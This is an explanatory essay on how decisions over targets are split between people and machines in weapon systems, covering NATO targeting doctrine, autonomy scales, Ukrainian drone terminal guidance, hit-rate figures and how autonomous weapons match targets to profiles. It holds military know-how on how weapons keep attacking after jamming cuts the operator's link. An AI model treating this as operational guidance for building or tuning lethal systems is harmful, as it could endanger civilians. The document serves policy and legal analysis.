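# Human and machine roles in weapon systems: deciding on a target and carrying out the decision

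## What separates deciding on a target from carrying out the decision?

An attack involves deciding which person or object to strike and then using force against it. A person or a machine can do either part. A rifleman does both, while a crew that fires a homing missile chooses the target and leaves much of the strike to the missile. A few weapons do both parts themselves. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study from the University of Exeter, gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. It searches for incoming threats, evaluates them and fires with no operator input during the engagement.

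A weapon has decision autonomy if a machine determines, without a person, which specific person or object the weapon will attack. It has execution autonomy if a machine carries out an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, for example by tracking the target and steering to it. Governments mostly use the terms "select" and "engage" instead. Under most definitions, a weapon system is autonomous if it can both select and engage targets by itself after a person has switched it on. Sari points out that there is no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. Armed forces also do much of their selecting before they launch any weapon.

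### How armed forces choose targets

Outside the armed forces, "targeting" usually means the last moments of an attack, as when an airstrike "targets" a building. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, adds that equipment names such as "targeting pod" (the sensor package that guides an aircraft's weapons) strengthen this impression. In military doctrine, targeting begins well before anyone uses force. Under the US joint doctrine in *JP 3-60* (2018), a target is any entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for engagement or other action. Something can therefore be a target for weeks without anyone having decided to attack it. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's manual for joint targeting, warns that calling something a target does not make it lawful to engage.

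The NATO process has a set order that begins with guidance. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, approves the broad target sets that may enter the process, and the commander sets objectives within them. Suppose the enemy's rocket artillery is among the approved sets. In target discovery, analysts locate and identify objects of interest, and one of them notices a long truck under some trees on a satellite image. The next step, target development, is to build a file on the truck. At the basic stage, the file records what the truck is, where it stands, what it does and why it matters. The intermediate stage completes the account of its function, and the truck joins a list of candidates.

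Intelligence staff then carry out quality control, which tests the accuracy of the supporting intelligence. Next, operations staff lead validation, which checks whether the target still fits the commander's objectives, whether attacking it would comply with international law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. A target that passes goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if, for example, nobody may strike it at certain hours. A separate no-strike list holds objects that law or policy protects. Prioritisation ranks the validated targets. Those that the commander approves make up the joint prioritized target list, which is a formal order to the subordinate commands to engage them.

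Before firing, the crew must still obtain positive identification, which means confirming by eye or by sensor that the object is the validated target. A commander with the authority to do so must also approve the engagement. Assessment of the results comes last and informs the next round of guidance.

No one person in this sequence picks the truck in a single act. Sari describes selection as the repeated narrowing of a pool of candidates, with political, operational, legal and intelligence criteria each removing some of them. The important step for telling the two kinds of autonomy apart is the one that narrows the pool from a kind of thing ("rocket launchers in this district") to an individual ("that truck"). Positive identification is hard to place because it can either confirm that choice or make it. A crew checking that the truck in the sight is the truck in the file confirms a choice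 that others have made. A weapon may run an outwardly similar check, comparing an unknown truck with a stored description of launchers and attacking because the two match, but in that case the check determines which truck is attacked.

The full procedure, which NATO calls deliberate targeting, takes time that a commander may not have. NATO uses a second procedure, dynamic targeting, for targets that staff did not detect, locate or select early enough to include in the plan. Dynamic targeting follows a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Staff find a possible target by detecting it, fix it by establishing its position and identity, and track it as it moves. The "target" step, which uses the word more narrowly than the rest of the doctrine, covers choosing a weapon and approving its use. After the engagement, staff exploit the strike for intelligence and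 assess its effect. According to Sari, staff apply the same criteria as in deliberate targeting, but less formally, and the file on the target may contain less information.

Even a launcher that fires and drives off within minutes need not go through the short sequence. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to associate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones, since planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets. A revised edition, announced in the *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026), treats dynamic targeting as a process rather than a type of mission. NATO's on-call targets fall between deliberate and dynamic targeting. Staff plan the strike in advance without setting a time, and crews normally carry it out through the dynamic procedure once someone has located the target.

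Machines already do parts of this work at every stage. Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, uses computer vision to detect and classify objects in video and satellite images, which is a form of discovery. Quality control has proved harder to automate, because judging whether a piece of intelligence is credible is hard to reduce to formal rules. Sari finds that no existing system automates the whole of target selection, even at headquarters, where computing power and time are most plentiful. A weapon in flight has much less of both. A weapon that selects its own target therefore carries out only a short part of the process, near the end, and relies on guidance, target descriptions and legal judgments that people or other systems supplied beforehand.

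### Three attacks on a rocket launcher

One example of a target is a mobile rocket launcher, a truck that carries a rack of rockets and moves after firing them. An armed force could attack it in at least three ways.

- **Case A.** An operator watches a drone's video feed, sees the launcher, picks it and fires a missile that homes on it.
- **Case B.** An operator sends a weapon to an area to find launchers. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, the stored description of a launcher, and attacks what matches. The operator does not choose the particular vehicle.
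- **Case C.** Software searches through images and signals and recommends one launcher. An officer approves the recommendation, and a missile homes on the launcher.

Case A has execution autonomy but no decision autonomy. In case B, the weapon both chooses the vehicle and carries out the attack. In case C, the missile carries out the attack as in case A, and the officer formally decides. This case is difficult because the officer may know little about the launcher beyond what the software presents. Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets but applies no force itself.

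Weapons like those in cases A and B have long been in service. A crew can fire an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, at a specific air defence radar they have identified. The Israeli Harpy, a small armed aircraft, loiters over an area and looks for any radar whose emissions match its library of hostile signatures.

The operator in case B still decides much, including the category of target, the search area and the time of launch. Sari concludes from this that target selection is never fully automated, even in a weapon like the Harpy, and that definitions should consider how work is divided between operator and machine. That seems right about the process as a whole, but cases A and B still differ, because an operator who sends a weapon against "launchers in this valley" leaves open which vehicles will fit the description. The difference grows the less the operator knows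 about what else is in the valley, and it nearly disappears if the operator knows that only one vehicle there could fit the description.

### The four functions

"Deciding" and "carrying out" are too coarse to describe what the machine does in each case, especially in case C. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each class can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate each to a different degree. The model is meant to help designers choose what to automate and how far. Its primary criterion is the effect on the people operating the system, and its secondary criteria are the reliability of the automation and the severity of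 its consequences.

In an attack on a launcher, a camera or radar acquires the information. Analysis identifies a shape in the image as a launcher rather than a timber lorry. Selection is the decision to attack that launcher. Implementation covers the weapon's launch, flight and detonation.

| Function | Case A: operator picks | Case B: weapon searches | Case C: software recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
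| Acquiring information | Operator, using a drone's camera | Weapon | Sensors that feed the software |
| Analysing it | Operator | Weapon | Software |
| Selecting the launcher | Operator | Weapon, within a category and area that people set | Software recommends, officer approves |
| Implementing the attack | Missile, once a person fires it | Weapon | Missile, once a person fires it |

Decision autonomy depends on who performs the selection, and execution autonomy on who performs the implementation. The cases can hardly be told apart by implementation alone, because a machine does the flying in all of them. The analysis row shows that in case C, as in case B, a machine and not a person has worked out that the vehicle is a launcher. The word "approves" tends to obscure this similarity.

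A homing missile has its own sensor and computer, so it too acquires information, analyses it and selects actions, many times a second. This still counts as implementation, because the action it selects is a steering correction towards a launcher that somebody has already picked. What a machine has "decided" depends on how broadly one defines its task. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) observe in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. They point to the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American competition for driverless cars, in which some entrants could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. Those entrants were semi-autonomous on the course as a whole and fully autonomous at following an empty road. In the table, the task is one whole attack, from looking for a launcher to hitting it.

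The four functions describe who does what, but they are a less reliable guide to how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, doubt that models of this kind describe what operators do in complex systems, and they report a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. Parasuraman and colleagues had themselves cautioned that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. The officer in case C, who checks a recommendation, is doing a different task from the operator in case A, who searches a video feed, and a person can be good at one and bad at the other.

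### The ten-level scale

An older scheme gives a machine's autonomy as a number from one to ten. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report by two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on remote-controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. Nobody could then build a robot that would do such work alone. Intermediate levels were a way to gain some of the benefits of autonomy while a person supervised. The original table filled three pages, and most later authors reproduce a condensed list, which in paraphrase runs:

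1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
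10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

In the launcher example, the choice of target is at level 1 in case A. In case B it is at level 10 if the weapon has no link to its operator, or level 6 if the operator has a short time to veto each attack. In case C it is at level 5. A missile that neither reports to anyone nor waits for anyone after launch flies at level 10 in all three cases. Rating the whole weapon by its most automated function therefore gives 10 in every case. Averaging the levels for choice and flight gives case A a score of 5.5, close to the level 5 for the officer's approval in case C, although the operator in case A found and picked the launcher without any advice from a computer.

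Sheridan and Verplank did not design the scale for this use. As Johnson and colleagues point out, the title of their table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels. The scale also mixes different things. Levels 2 to 4 concern who draws up the options, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports after it has acted.

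A higher number need not mean that the machine has more influence. Software at level 3 only shortens a list of options, but if the person has no other way of learning what the options are, much of the power may lie with whatever compiles the list. Johnson and colleagues raise this possibility as an objection to ranking the levels at all. Suppose that the software in case C examines forty vehicles and shows the officer one. The officer can refuse that one, but cannot compare it with the other thirty-nine or notice a launcher that the software mistook for a lorry.

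Johnson and colleagues also separate two everyday senses of "autonomy" that a single number combines. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a task without outside help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A machine rated semi-autonomous, in the middle of the scale, can be fully self-sufficient because it performs every part of the task, yet not self-directed at all because it does nothing until a person asks. The missile in case A, for example, needs no help to reach the launcher but had no part in choosing it as a target.

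The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, rejected levels of autonomy in 2012. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin 2016), a working paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that the board concluded defining them was a waste of time and money. The board reasoned that people supervise every system to some degree, so no fully autonomous weapon exists. This reasoning has some force against rating a weapon with one number, but it is too broad as an account of weapons. If any supervision at any point is enough, cases A and B are classed as the same, regardless of who picked the launcher.

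### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate more often uses three labels than a ten-level scale. In Boulanin's account, a human is "in the loop" when the machine needs human input at some stage of its task. Such systems are also called "semi-autonomous", though US policy defines that word more narrowly, in terms of targets that an operator has selected. A human is "on the loop" when the machine can operate independently but a person oversees it and can intervene if something goes wrong. A human is "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene. Some systems can switch between these arrangements as the mission or the rules require, which engineers call sliding autonomy.

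The labels share the scale's main defect, since they do not specify which function the loop covers. Once the missile in case A is in the air with no link back to the operator, the human is out of the loop for the flight. But the same human was in the loop for choosing the launcher, and made that choice alone. Both descriptions are correct, so someone can use one to make the weapon sound alarming or the other to make it sound harmless.

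"In the loop" is also too broad a category. It covers case A, where a person found the launcher, and case C, where software found it and a person approved it. Read loosely, it even covers case B, because somebody had to send the weapon, which is human input at some stage.

The distinction between "on" and "out of" the loop is about whether anyone can stop the attack, not who chose the target. Adding a video link and an abort button to the weapon in case B moves the human from out of the loop to on it, but the weapon still picks launchers exactly as before. How useful the button is depends on whether the operator is watching, understands the picture and has time to react. Johnson and colleagues noticed a similar gap in Sheridan and Verplank's level 6. The level requires a person to follow the machine's activity closely enough to halt it, but the table contains no function for halting.

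Boulanin proposes describing individual functions as autonomous, rather than whole systems. The working paper sorts these functions into five areas: mobility, management of the machine's condition, cooperation with other machines and with people, battlefield intelligence, and the use of force. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself has much autonomy in mobility. If its operator picks every target, it has no decision autonomy, and the legal and ethical objections to machines that choose whom to attack do not apply to its ability to fly itself.

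The functional approach also helps avoid confusing autonomy with sophistication. Engineers often rank machines as automatic, automated or autonomous by how well they cope with uncertainty, although Boulanin notes that experts disagree about where the borders lie. It is hard to tell from such a ranking who picks the target. The missile in case A might carry a far more capable computer, to keep its aim on a moving truck through smoke and decoys, than the weapon in case B, which might only compare a heat or radar signature with a short stored list.

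## How does a weapon carry out a decision that a person has made?

The missile in case A homes on a launcher that the operator has picked. It carries data for finding the launcher, such as a map coordinate, a stored image or a track (a running estimate of the launcher's position from sensor readings), but not the operator's reasons for picking it. Weapons with execution autonomy differ mainly in which kind of data represents the human choice and in how long a person can still change that choice.

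### Manual guidance

Under manual guidance, a person steers the weapon until it hits, so nothing in the weapon has to represent the person's choice of target. The most common current example is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot flies into the target while watching its camera view through goggles. The pilot can turn the drone away at any moment as long as the radio link works.

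The radio link between a first-person-view (FPV) drone and its operator often fails before impact. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) is a former Slovak officer's account of six months on a Ukrainian FPV team. As a drone descends, hills and buildings start to block the signal from an operator who may be 10 kilometres away. Some operators respond by flying the drone higher, pointing it at the target and hoping that inertia will carry it there once they lose control, so neither a person nor a computer is aiming it in its last moments of flight.

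Even when the link works, the pilot sees a delayed picture. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signal delays of two to three seconds. A truck moving at 10 metres per second covers 20 to 30 metres in that time, so the pilot has to aim ahead of where it appears in the goggles.

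### Flight to fixed coordinates

A person chooses a location, and the weapon repeatedly compares its own position with that location and steers toward it. It strikes whatever is there when it arrives. This is rarely a problem with a refinery, which doesn't move. But if the target is a launcher that drives off after firing, the weapon will hit an empty field or anyone who has since parked there. The person can't change the choice after launch unless the weapon can receive new coordinates in flight.

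Ukraine's long-range attack drones fly much of their route by following a plan that people made beforehand. According to CSIS, a typical path has more than 1,000 waypoints, which planners lay out to avoid Russian air defences. An onboard computer works out where the drone is by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite and terrain data. People choose the target well before the attack. One operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that has hit many Russian oil refineries, described receiving a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages from analysts the operator had never met. When CSIS published its study, the Lyutyi's final approach was still mainly manual, so a person could check the target again before the strike. DroneXL (2026) reports that Ukraine deliberately has people select deep-strike targets because these drones spend hours over civilian areas.

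### Lock-on before and after launch

Locking on means making the weapon's seeker, the sensor it steers by, follow one particular object. In lock-on before launch, a gunner puts the target launcher in the sight, the seeker stores the target's image or heat pattern, and the gunner checks that the seeker is following the right vehicle before firing. The American Javelin anti-tank missile can work this way. The missile uses the stored image to follow the target the gunner chose, and its computer keeps updating the image as the target turns and grows larger in view.

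A major advantage of this method is that the gunner sees both the target and the lock when deciding whether to fire. However, the gunner needs a view of the target from the launch point, which also puts the gunner in the target's view. If the missile has no link back to the gunner, the gunner cannot change anything after pulling the trigger.

With lock-on after launch, the weapon flies towards the area before a person picks the target through its camera. CSIS describes how this works with the VGI-9, a targeting system for Ukrainian FPV drones. The pilot flies the drone to the area, searches the video, confirms a target by eye and switches on the lock. The onboard computer then flies the final descent. While the link lasts, the pilot can still adjust the drone's course slightly, for example towards the thinnest armour on a tank. In a similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law,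 flipping a switch draws a red square around the target. One algorithm then follows the object in the square while another flies the drone.

The pilot chooses the target late and from close by, so the information used to make the choice is seconds old at impact. A weapon can also lock on after launch with nobody watching, which is case B.

### Terminal guidance without a radio link

Terminal guidance is automatic steering over the last part of a flight. Bondar told Breaking Defense (*Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, 2025) that on Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance, a person selects the target and the software then flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres. The main purpose is to let a drone that has already locked on keep going after jamming cuts its signal. Jamming is often worst close to the target because crews mount portable jammers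 on valuable vehicles.

In this case, the drone carries out the pilot's choice by tracking an image of the target, and the pilot can change that choice only while commands still get through. The pilot does not know in advance when they will stop getting through. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quote a pilot on a 20-kilometre strike against what appeared to be a tank, which would have been impossible without such guidance. A Russian intercept of a drone's video feed, described in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, also shows the drone locking on and continuing after it loses its signal.

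The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that can circle before it dives on a target. Earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Their operators flew them largely by hand and had to give up control only for the final dive. The dive was a small part of the flight, but during it the operator could no longer count on stopping the attack.

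Terminal guidance was rare until recently. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine contracted for in 2024, CSIS could identify only 10,000 with AI enhancements, about 0.5 per cent. In June 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) still concluded that neither side had used AI drones at scale. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use on short-range quadcopters to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026.

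The Hornet, one of those fixed-wing drones, has a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in three months, most with AI guidance and targeting. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, says drones of this class home in on targets semi-autonomously. But Janes also lists autonomous target detection among the Hornet's functions, so it is unclear from the number of strikes how often a person chose the target. Most unmanned systems still depend on their operators. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a typical FPV strike involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

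### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the SBU, Ukraine's security service, attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with quadcopters hidden in trucks. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, says the SBU used 117 first-person-view (FPV) drones, which took off within 5 to 10 kilometres of the bases. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft.

Published accounts disagree about who or what was flying the drones in Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web. An SBU source told the Kyiv Post that people operated them remotely in real time. A later SBU statement, reproduced in Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes*, described a mix of manual control and AI. According to that statement, some drones lost their signal, continued on a preplanned route with the help of AI, and detonated on contact with "a specifically designated target". Chatham House's *Ukraine’s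 Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) identifies the autopilot as ArduPilot, an old open-source program popular with hobbyists. Janes judged that the software could fly the drones between waypoints and that operators probably took over near the aircraft. Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* infers from the flight patterns that manual control on site was very unlikely.

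Much of this dispute is about steering, not about who chose the targets. RBC-Ukraine reports that the operators received specific targets and little other information, which fits the SBU's version and suggests execution autonomy. Parked bombers also suit this kind of autonomy, because a coordinate or stored route remains valid until the aircraft is moved.

Just Security reports that operators selected the final "target groups" on their screens, and that the drones could identify and prioritise targets using onboard computer vision. If a drone lost its signal and then picked one bomber from a row, the drone itself made part of the choice. The public accounts do not establish whether any drone did so.

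### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from very different sources. Jajcay kept statistics on one team's sorties. CSIS drew on interviews in which people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on the numbers. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives early results for The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module, including those from the Nemesis brigade. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a sergeant near Pokrovsk gives the figure for the HF-1, an earlier drone from the German company Helsing. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* takes its estimate for the Hornet from a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones.

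| Weapon | Guidance at the end | Share that hit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drones of one team, 2024–25 | Manual | 43% of sorties | Jajcay's count |
| FPV drones in general | Manual | 10–20% | Interviews by CSIS |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | Automatic | 70–80% | Interviews by CSIS |
| TFL-1 in trials | Automatic | 10 of 10 | UAS Vision |
| TFL-1 in combat | Automatic | About 50% of the first 20 uses | Nemesis brigade, in UAS Vision |
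| HF-1 near Pokrovsk | AI-assisted | Over 50% | Unit sergeant, in DW |
| Hornet | Automatic | Above 80% | Telegram channel, in Modern Ghana |

These numbers depend heavily on what people count. Jajcay's 43% falls to between 20% and 30% when it includes missions the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. CSIS does not state a denominator for its interview figures, and its study adds that crews expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point.

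Jajcay's breakdown of failures allows a rough check on the claimed benefit. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the team's sorties, unannounced Ukrainian jamming about 3%, and interference from other drones at least 3%. If terminal guidance had saved all of those flights and each had hit its target, the rate would have risen from 43% to about 80%. That is close to the upper figure from CSIS, but it is less than a doubling. The real gain would have been smaller, because some of those drones must have lost their signal before the pilot had anything to lock on to. The three- to fourfold gain in the CSIS study requires a baseline as low as 10–20%, which is plausible for new pilots but not for Jajcay's team.

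The TFL-1's combat record is too short to show whether terminal guidance raises the hit rate. It hit ten times in twenty uses, so its true rate could reasonably lie anywhere from about 27% to 73%, a range that includes Jajcay's figure of 43% without terminal guidance. The manufacturer claims two to four times as many hits with the module, and Smith (2026), in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*, reports the same multiple for a newer drone that carries it. However, Defence Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data. On this evidence, terminal guidance probably helps a good deal where jamming is heavy and helps weak pilots most, but there is little reason to trust the exact multiples.

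Unnamed sources in RBC-Ukraine's *More effective than Shaheds* (2026) say that 10–12% of Ukrainian long-range drones, or a little more, hit their designated targets. These drones have to cross hundreds of kilometres of defended airspace, so the low rate does not show that their guidance is worse than an FPV drone's.

Most of these figures also do not show whether the weapon hit the object that the person chose, which is important for human control. Jajcay counted a sortie as a success only if the drone reached the intended target, identified it correctly and exploded. A drone that dives into the wrong truck might count as a hit under a looser definition.

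### How a strike can depart from the decision

The simplest difficulty is a moving target, because the tracking software has to predict where it will be and find it again in each new image. CSIS reports that the VGI-9 can strike vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres per hour. But a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years told the Institute for the Study of War in May 2025 that the technology was "raw" and had trouble with moving targets. The manufacturer also said that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, whereas CSIS reports an average range of one kilometre for automatic recognition in combat. The two accounts may describe different cameras and software, but the people quoted by CSIS often had products to sell.

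The lock can also pass to another object. The Institute for the Study of War describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3, a loitering munition, locks on to an armoured vehicle and then swerves at the last minute into a pile of debris. Tracking software follows a pattern of light and dark that resembles the pattern in the previous image. If smoke briefly hides the vehicle and something nearby resembles that earlier pattern more closely than the smoke does, the software may follow that object instead, and nothing in the weapon detects that the target has changed.

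Some systems are designed to move the aim. The pilot whom Pavlov and Hunder quote explained that the guidance software is trained to recognise motorcycles, cars and other objects. If the pilot sets a point during the approach, two or three kilometres away from a car, the system "will already adjust to it". This is useful when the pilot marks a point slightly off a lone car. But if two cars are near the point, the software's adjustment determines which one the drone hits, and the pilot has chosen only the spot.

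Decoys can lead an operator to choose the wrong target or prevent a weapon from hitting the right one. An inflatable tank may fool the operator, and the weapon then strikes it as instructed. It may also draw the weapon away after the operator has locked on to a real tank. Automation can help with both problems if the software recognises decoys that people miss. However, CSIS reports that recognition software can counter decoys but can also be confounded by them, and developers have to keep retraining their models. Software may also fail to recognise a target's condition. A pilot told DW that Helsing's newer HX-2, which can propose targets to its pilot, could not tell whether a vehicle had already been destroyed.

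Even when it works as intended, a weapon can harm civilians who arrive after the decision. Suppose a bus stops next to the launcher after the operator has locked on. The drone's camera may show the bus clearly, but the software only tracks the launcher, and the bus affects the tracking only if it blocks the view. The operator judged the risk to bystanders from the scene at the time of the decision, and the weapon cannot reassess it. The scene has only seconds to change after a lock from a few hundred metres away, but a whole shift of workers can arrive during a flight of several hours to a coordinate.

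### Calling off an attack

The safest time to abort is before the weapon begins its attack. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. According to a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort once the drone has identified a possible target, so the drone does not attack if the operator does nothing.

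After lock-on, the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes. While the link works, an operator may be able to release the lock or steer away. On some loitering munitions, an operator can also order a wave-off, which breaks off the dive and keeps the weapon in the air for another attempt. All of this takes time, and if the picture is two or three seconds old, the pilot may not see a person step out from behind the launcher until after the drone has exploded. As CSIS describes them, the VGI-9's small corrections are meant for adjusting where the weapon hits, which is different from reliably cancelling the attack.

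Once the link is lost, only a rule set beforehand can stop the weapon. Such a rule could make it climb to try to restore contact, fly to a safe place, or disarm itself. Boulanin lists returning to base after losing communication as an ordinary mobility function. But if a drone built to get through jamming followed such a rule, an enemy could stop every attack by switching on a jammer. The drones that Pavlov and Hunder describe can therefore keep flying towards the target when the link is jammed. This makes them effective, but it also means that the pilot cannot call off the attack in the conditions they were designed for.

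A narrower rule could avoid part of this conflict. It might let the weapon continue without a radio link as long as its own camera tracks the target, but require it to break off the attack if the camera loses sight of the target for too long.

### When execution turns into selection

An invented example shows how far a target can move while it is hidden from a weapon's camera. An operator locks a weapon on to a launcher driving at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour). Trees then hide the launcher for 60 seconds. It may have turned, stopped or driven straight on, so it could be anywhere within 600 metres of its last observed position, an area of 1.13 square kilometres.

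Suppose the district contains, on average, two other vehicles per square kilometre that the weapon's software cannot distinguish from the launcher, scattered at random and independently of each other. The expected number of these look-alikes in the circle is 2 × 1.13, or about 2.26, and the chance that the circle contains at least one is 1 − e^(−2.26), or about 90%. After 5 seconds, the radius is 50 metres, the expected number is 0.016, and the chance is under 2%. After 20 seconds, the chance is about 22%. The risk rises quickly because the area of the circle grows with the square of the time.

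The weapon can still find the right vehicle when there is a look-alike in the circle. If it detects every candidate and picks one at random, it finds the right vehicle more than 99% of the time after 5 seconds and about 40% of the time after 60 seconds.

Real vehicles are not scattered at random. A launcher in a convoy has look-alikes within 50 metres from the start, so the 5-second figure would be much too low. On an empty forest track, the 60-second figure would be too high. Better recognition software lowers the risk by reducing the number of vehicles that count as look-alikes. In all these cases, the risk still rises with time. After 5 seconds, the weapon is almost certainly resuming the attack that the operator ordered. After 60 seconds, it is searching an area for something that fits a description and attacking what it finds, although the operator chose one vehicle. A weapon can therefore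 go from carrying out a person's decision to selecting a target itself, with no change in its settings, simply because the person's information is out of date.

Just Security describes a similar case at a larger scale. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. US policy lets an operator select this kind of group as a whole for a semi-autonomous weapon. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. At the speed in the invented example, a vehicle could have travelled 12 kilometres in 20 minutes, and a tank found near the original position might never have been part of the formation.

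## How does a weapon choose a target by itself?

In case B, the operator never picked a particular vehicle, so the weapon searches for launchers and has no original target to lose track of. In 2019 Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy, described weapons of this kind as applying force to a "what" rather than to a "where and when". Unlike a gunner firing an ordinary shell, who chooses a place and time, the operator in case B chooses a kind of object. The place and time of the strike then depend on where and when the sensors detect something that fits.

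### What people set before launch

People first choose the category of object that the weapon may attack, in this example mobile rocket launchers. They can do this without any particular launcher in mind. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of the Exeter study, Sari points out that someone can know that launchers are military targets without knowing whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

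The profile translates the category into something a sensor can measure. Landmines have some of the crudest profiles. In an example from Article 36, one common type of anti-personnel mine explodes when something heavier than 10 kilograms presses on it. Its designers meant it for soldiers, but farmers and cattle also fit the profile. An anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kilograms has a narrower profile because fewer things press that hard. Other weapons have profiles based on a heat pattern, the sound of a ship or a radar signature. None of this requires artificial intelligence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons.

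A launcher is harder to describe than a weight because it looks different from the front and from the side, with its rack raised or lowered, and under a net. Developers therefore train software on example images, and the software learns features that tend to go with launchers. Sari calls these proxy features because they stand in for the facts that make the object a lawful target. For example, the software might respond to a row of tubes above a truck bed, which could also be a load of drainpipes.

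Few objects fit a profile perfectly, so people also set a match threshold, which is how closely an object must fit before the weapon may attack it. With a lower threshold, the weapon finds more launchers, including those partly covered by mud or branches, but also attacks more lorries.

Finally, people limit where and when the weapon may search. These limits determine which other objects the software must distinguish from a launcher, but they do not change how well it recognises one.

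### What the weapon does after activation

Suppose the weapon's camera detects six vehicles on a road. The software scores each from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the launcher profile, and the people who prepared the mission set the threshold at 0.90. Four vehicles score below 0.5, and the weapon ignores them. The other two score 0.97 and 0.93, so both qualify. The weapon picks between them using a rule that people wrote earlier, such as "highest score" or "nearest first".

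The weapon then tracks the chosen vehicle while approaching it and may compare it with the profile again at closer range. If the score stays above the threshold, the weapon strikes. If the closer view shows a crane rather than a rack of rockets, the score drops below the threshold and the weapon goes back to searching.

People wrote every rule in this sequence, but none of them knew that the rules would apply to these two vehicles or which one would rank higher. In this sense the machine, not a person, chose the target.

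### Phalanx, Harpy and SPICE-250

Existing weapons differ widely in how much the machine decides. Once the crew activates a ship's Phalanx gun, it selects which incoming threat to shoot at and when. But it chooses only among things approaching the ship, and the crew always knows where the gun is. According to the ICRC, the people supervising such close-in defences can cancel or suspend an attack.

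The Harpy searches for hostile radars, and its crew can launch it without knowing where any are. Sari contrasts it with an anti-radiation missile fired at a known radar, which has only a short flight in which to find its target. The Harpy can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles, so it selects which radar to attack, and exactly where and when. If that radar switches off before impact, the Harpy automatically breaks off the attack.

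Sari nevertheless puts the Harpy at the conservative end of the range. The Harpy matches hostile radar emissions, which also define its target category, so the software does not have to infer the category from something else. It also strikes as soon as it confirms a match, which leaves little time for the target to change. However, a match gives no information about people near the radar.

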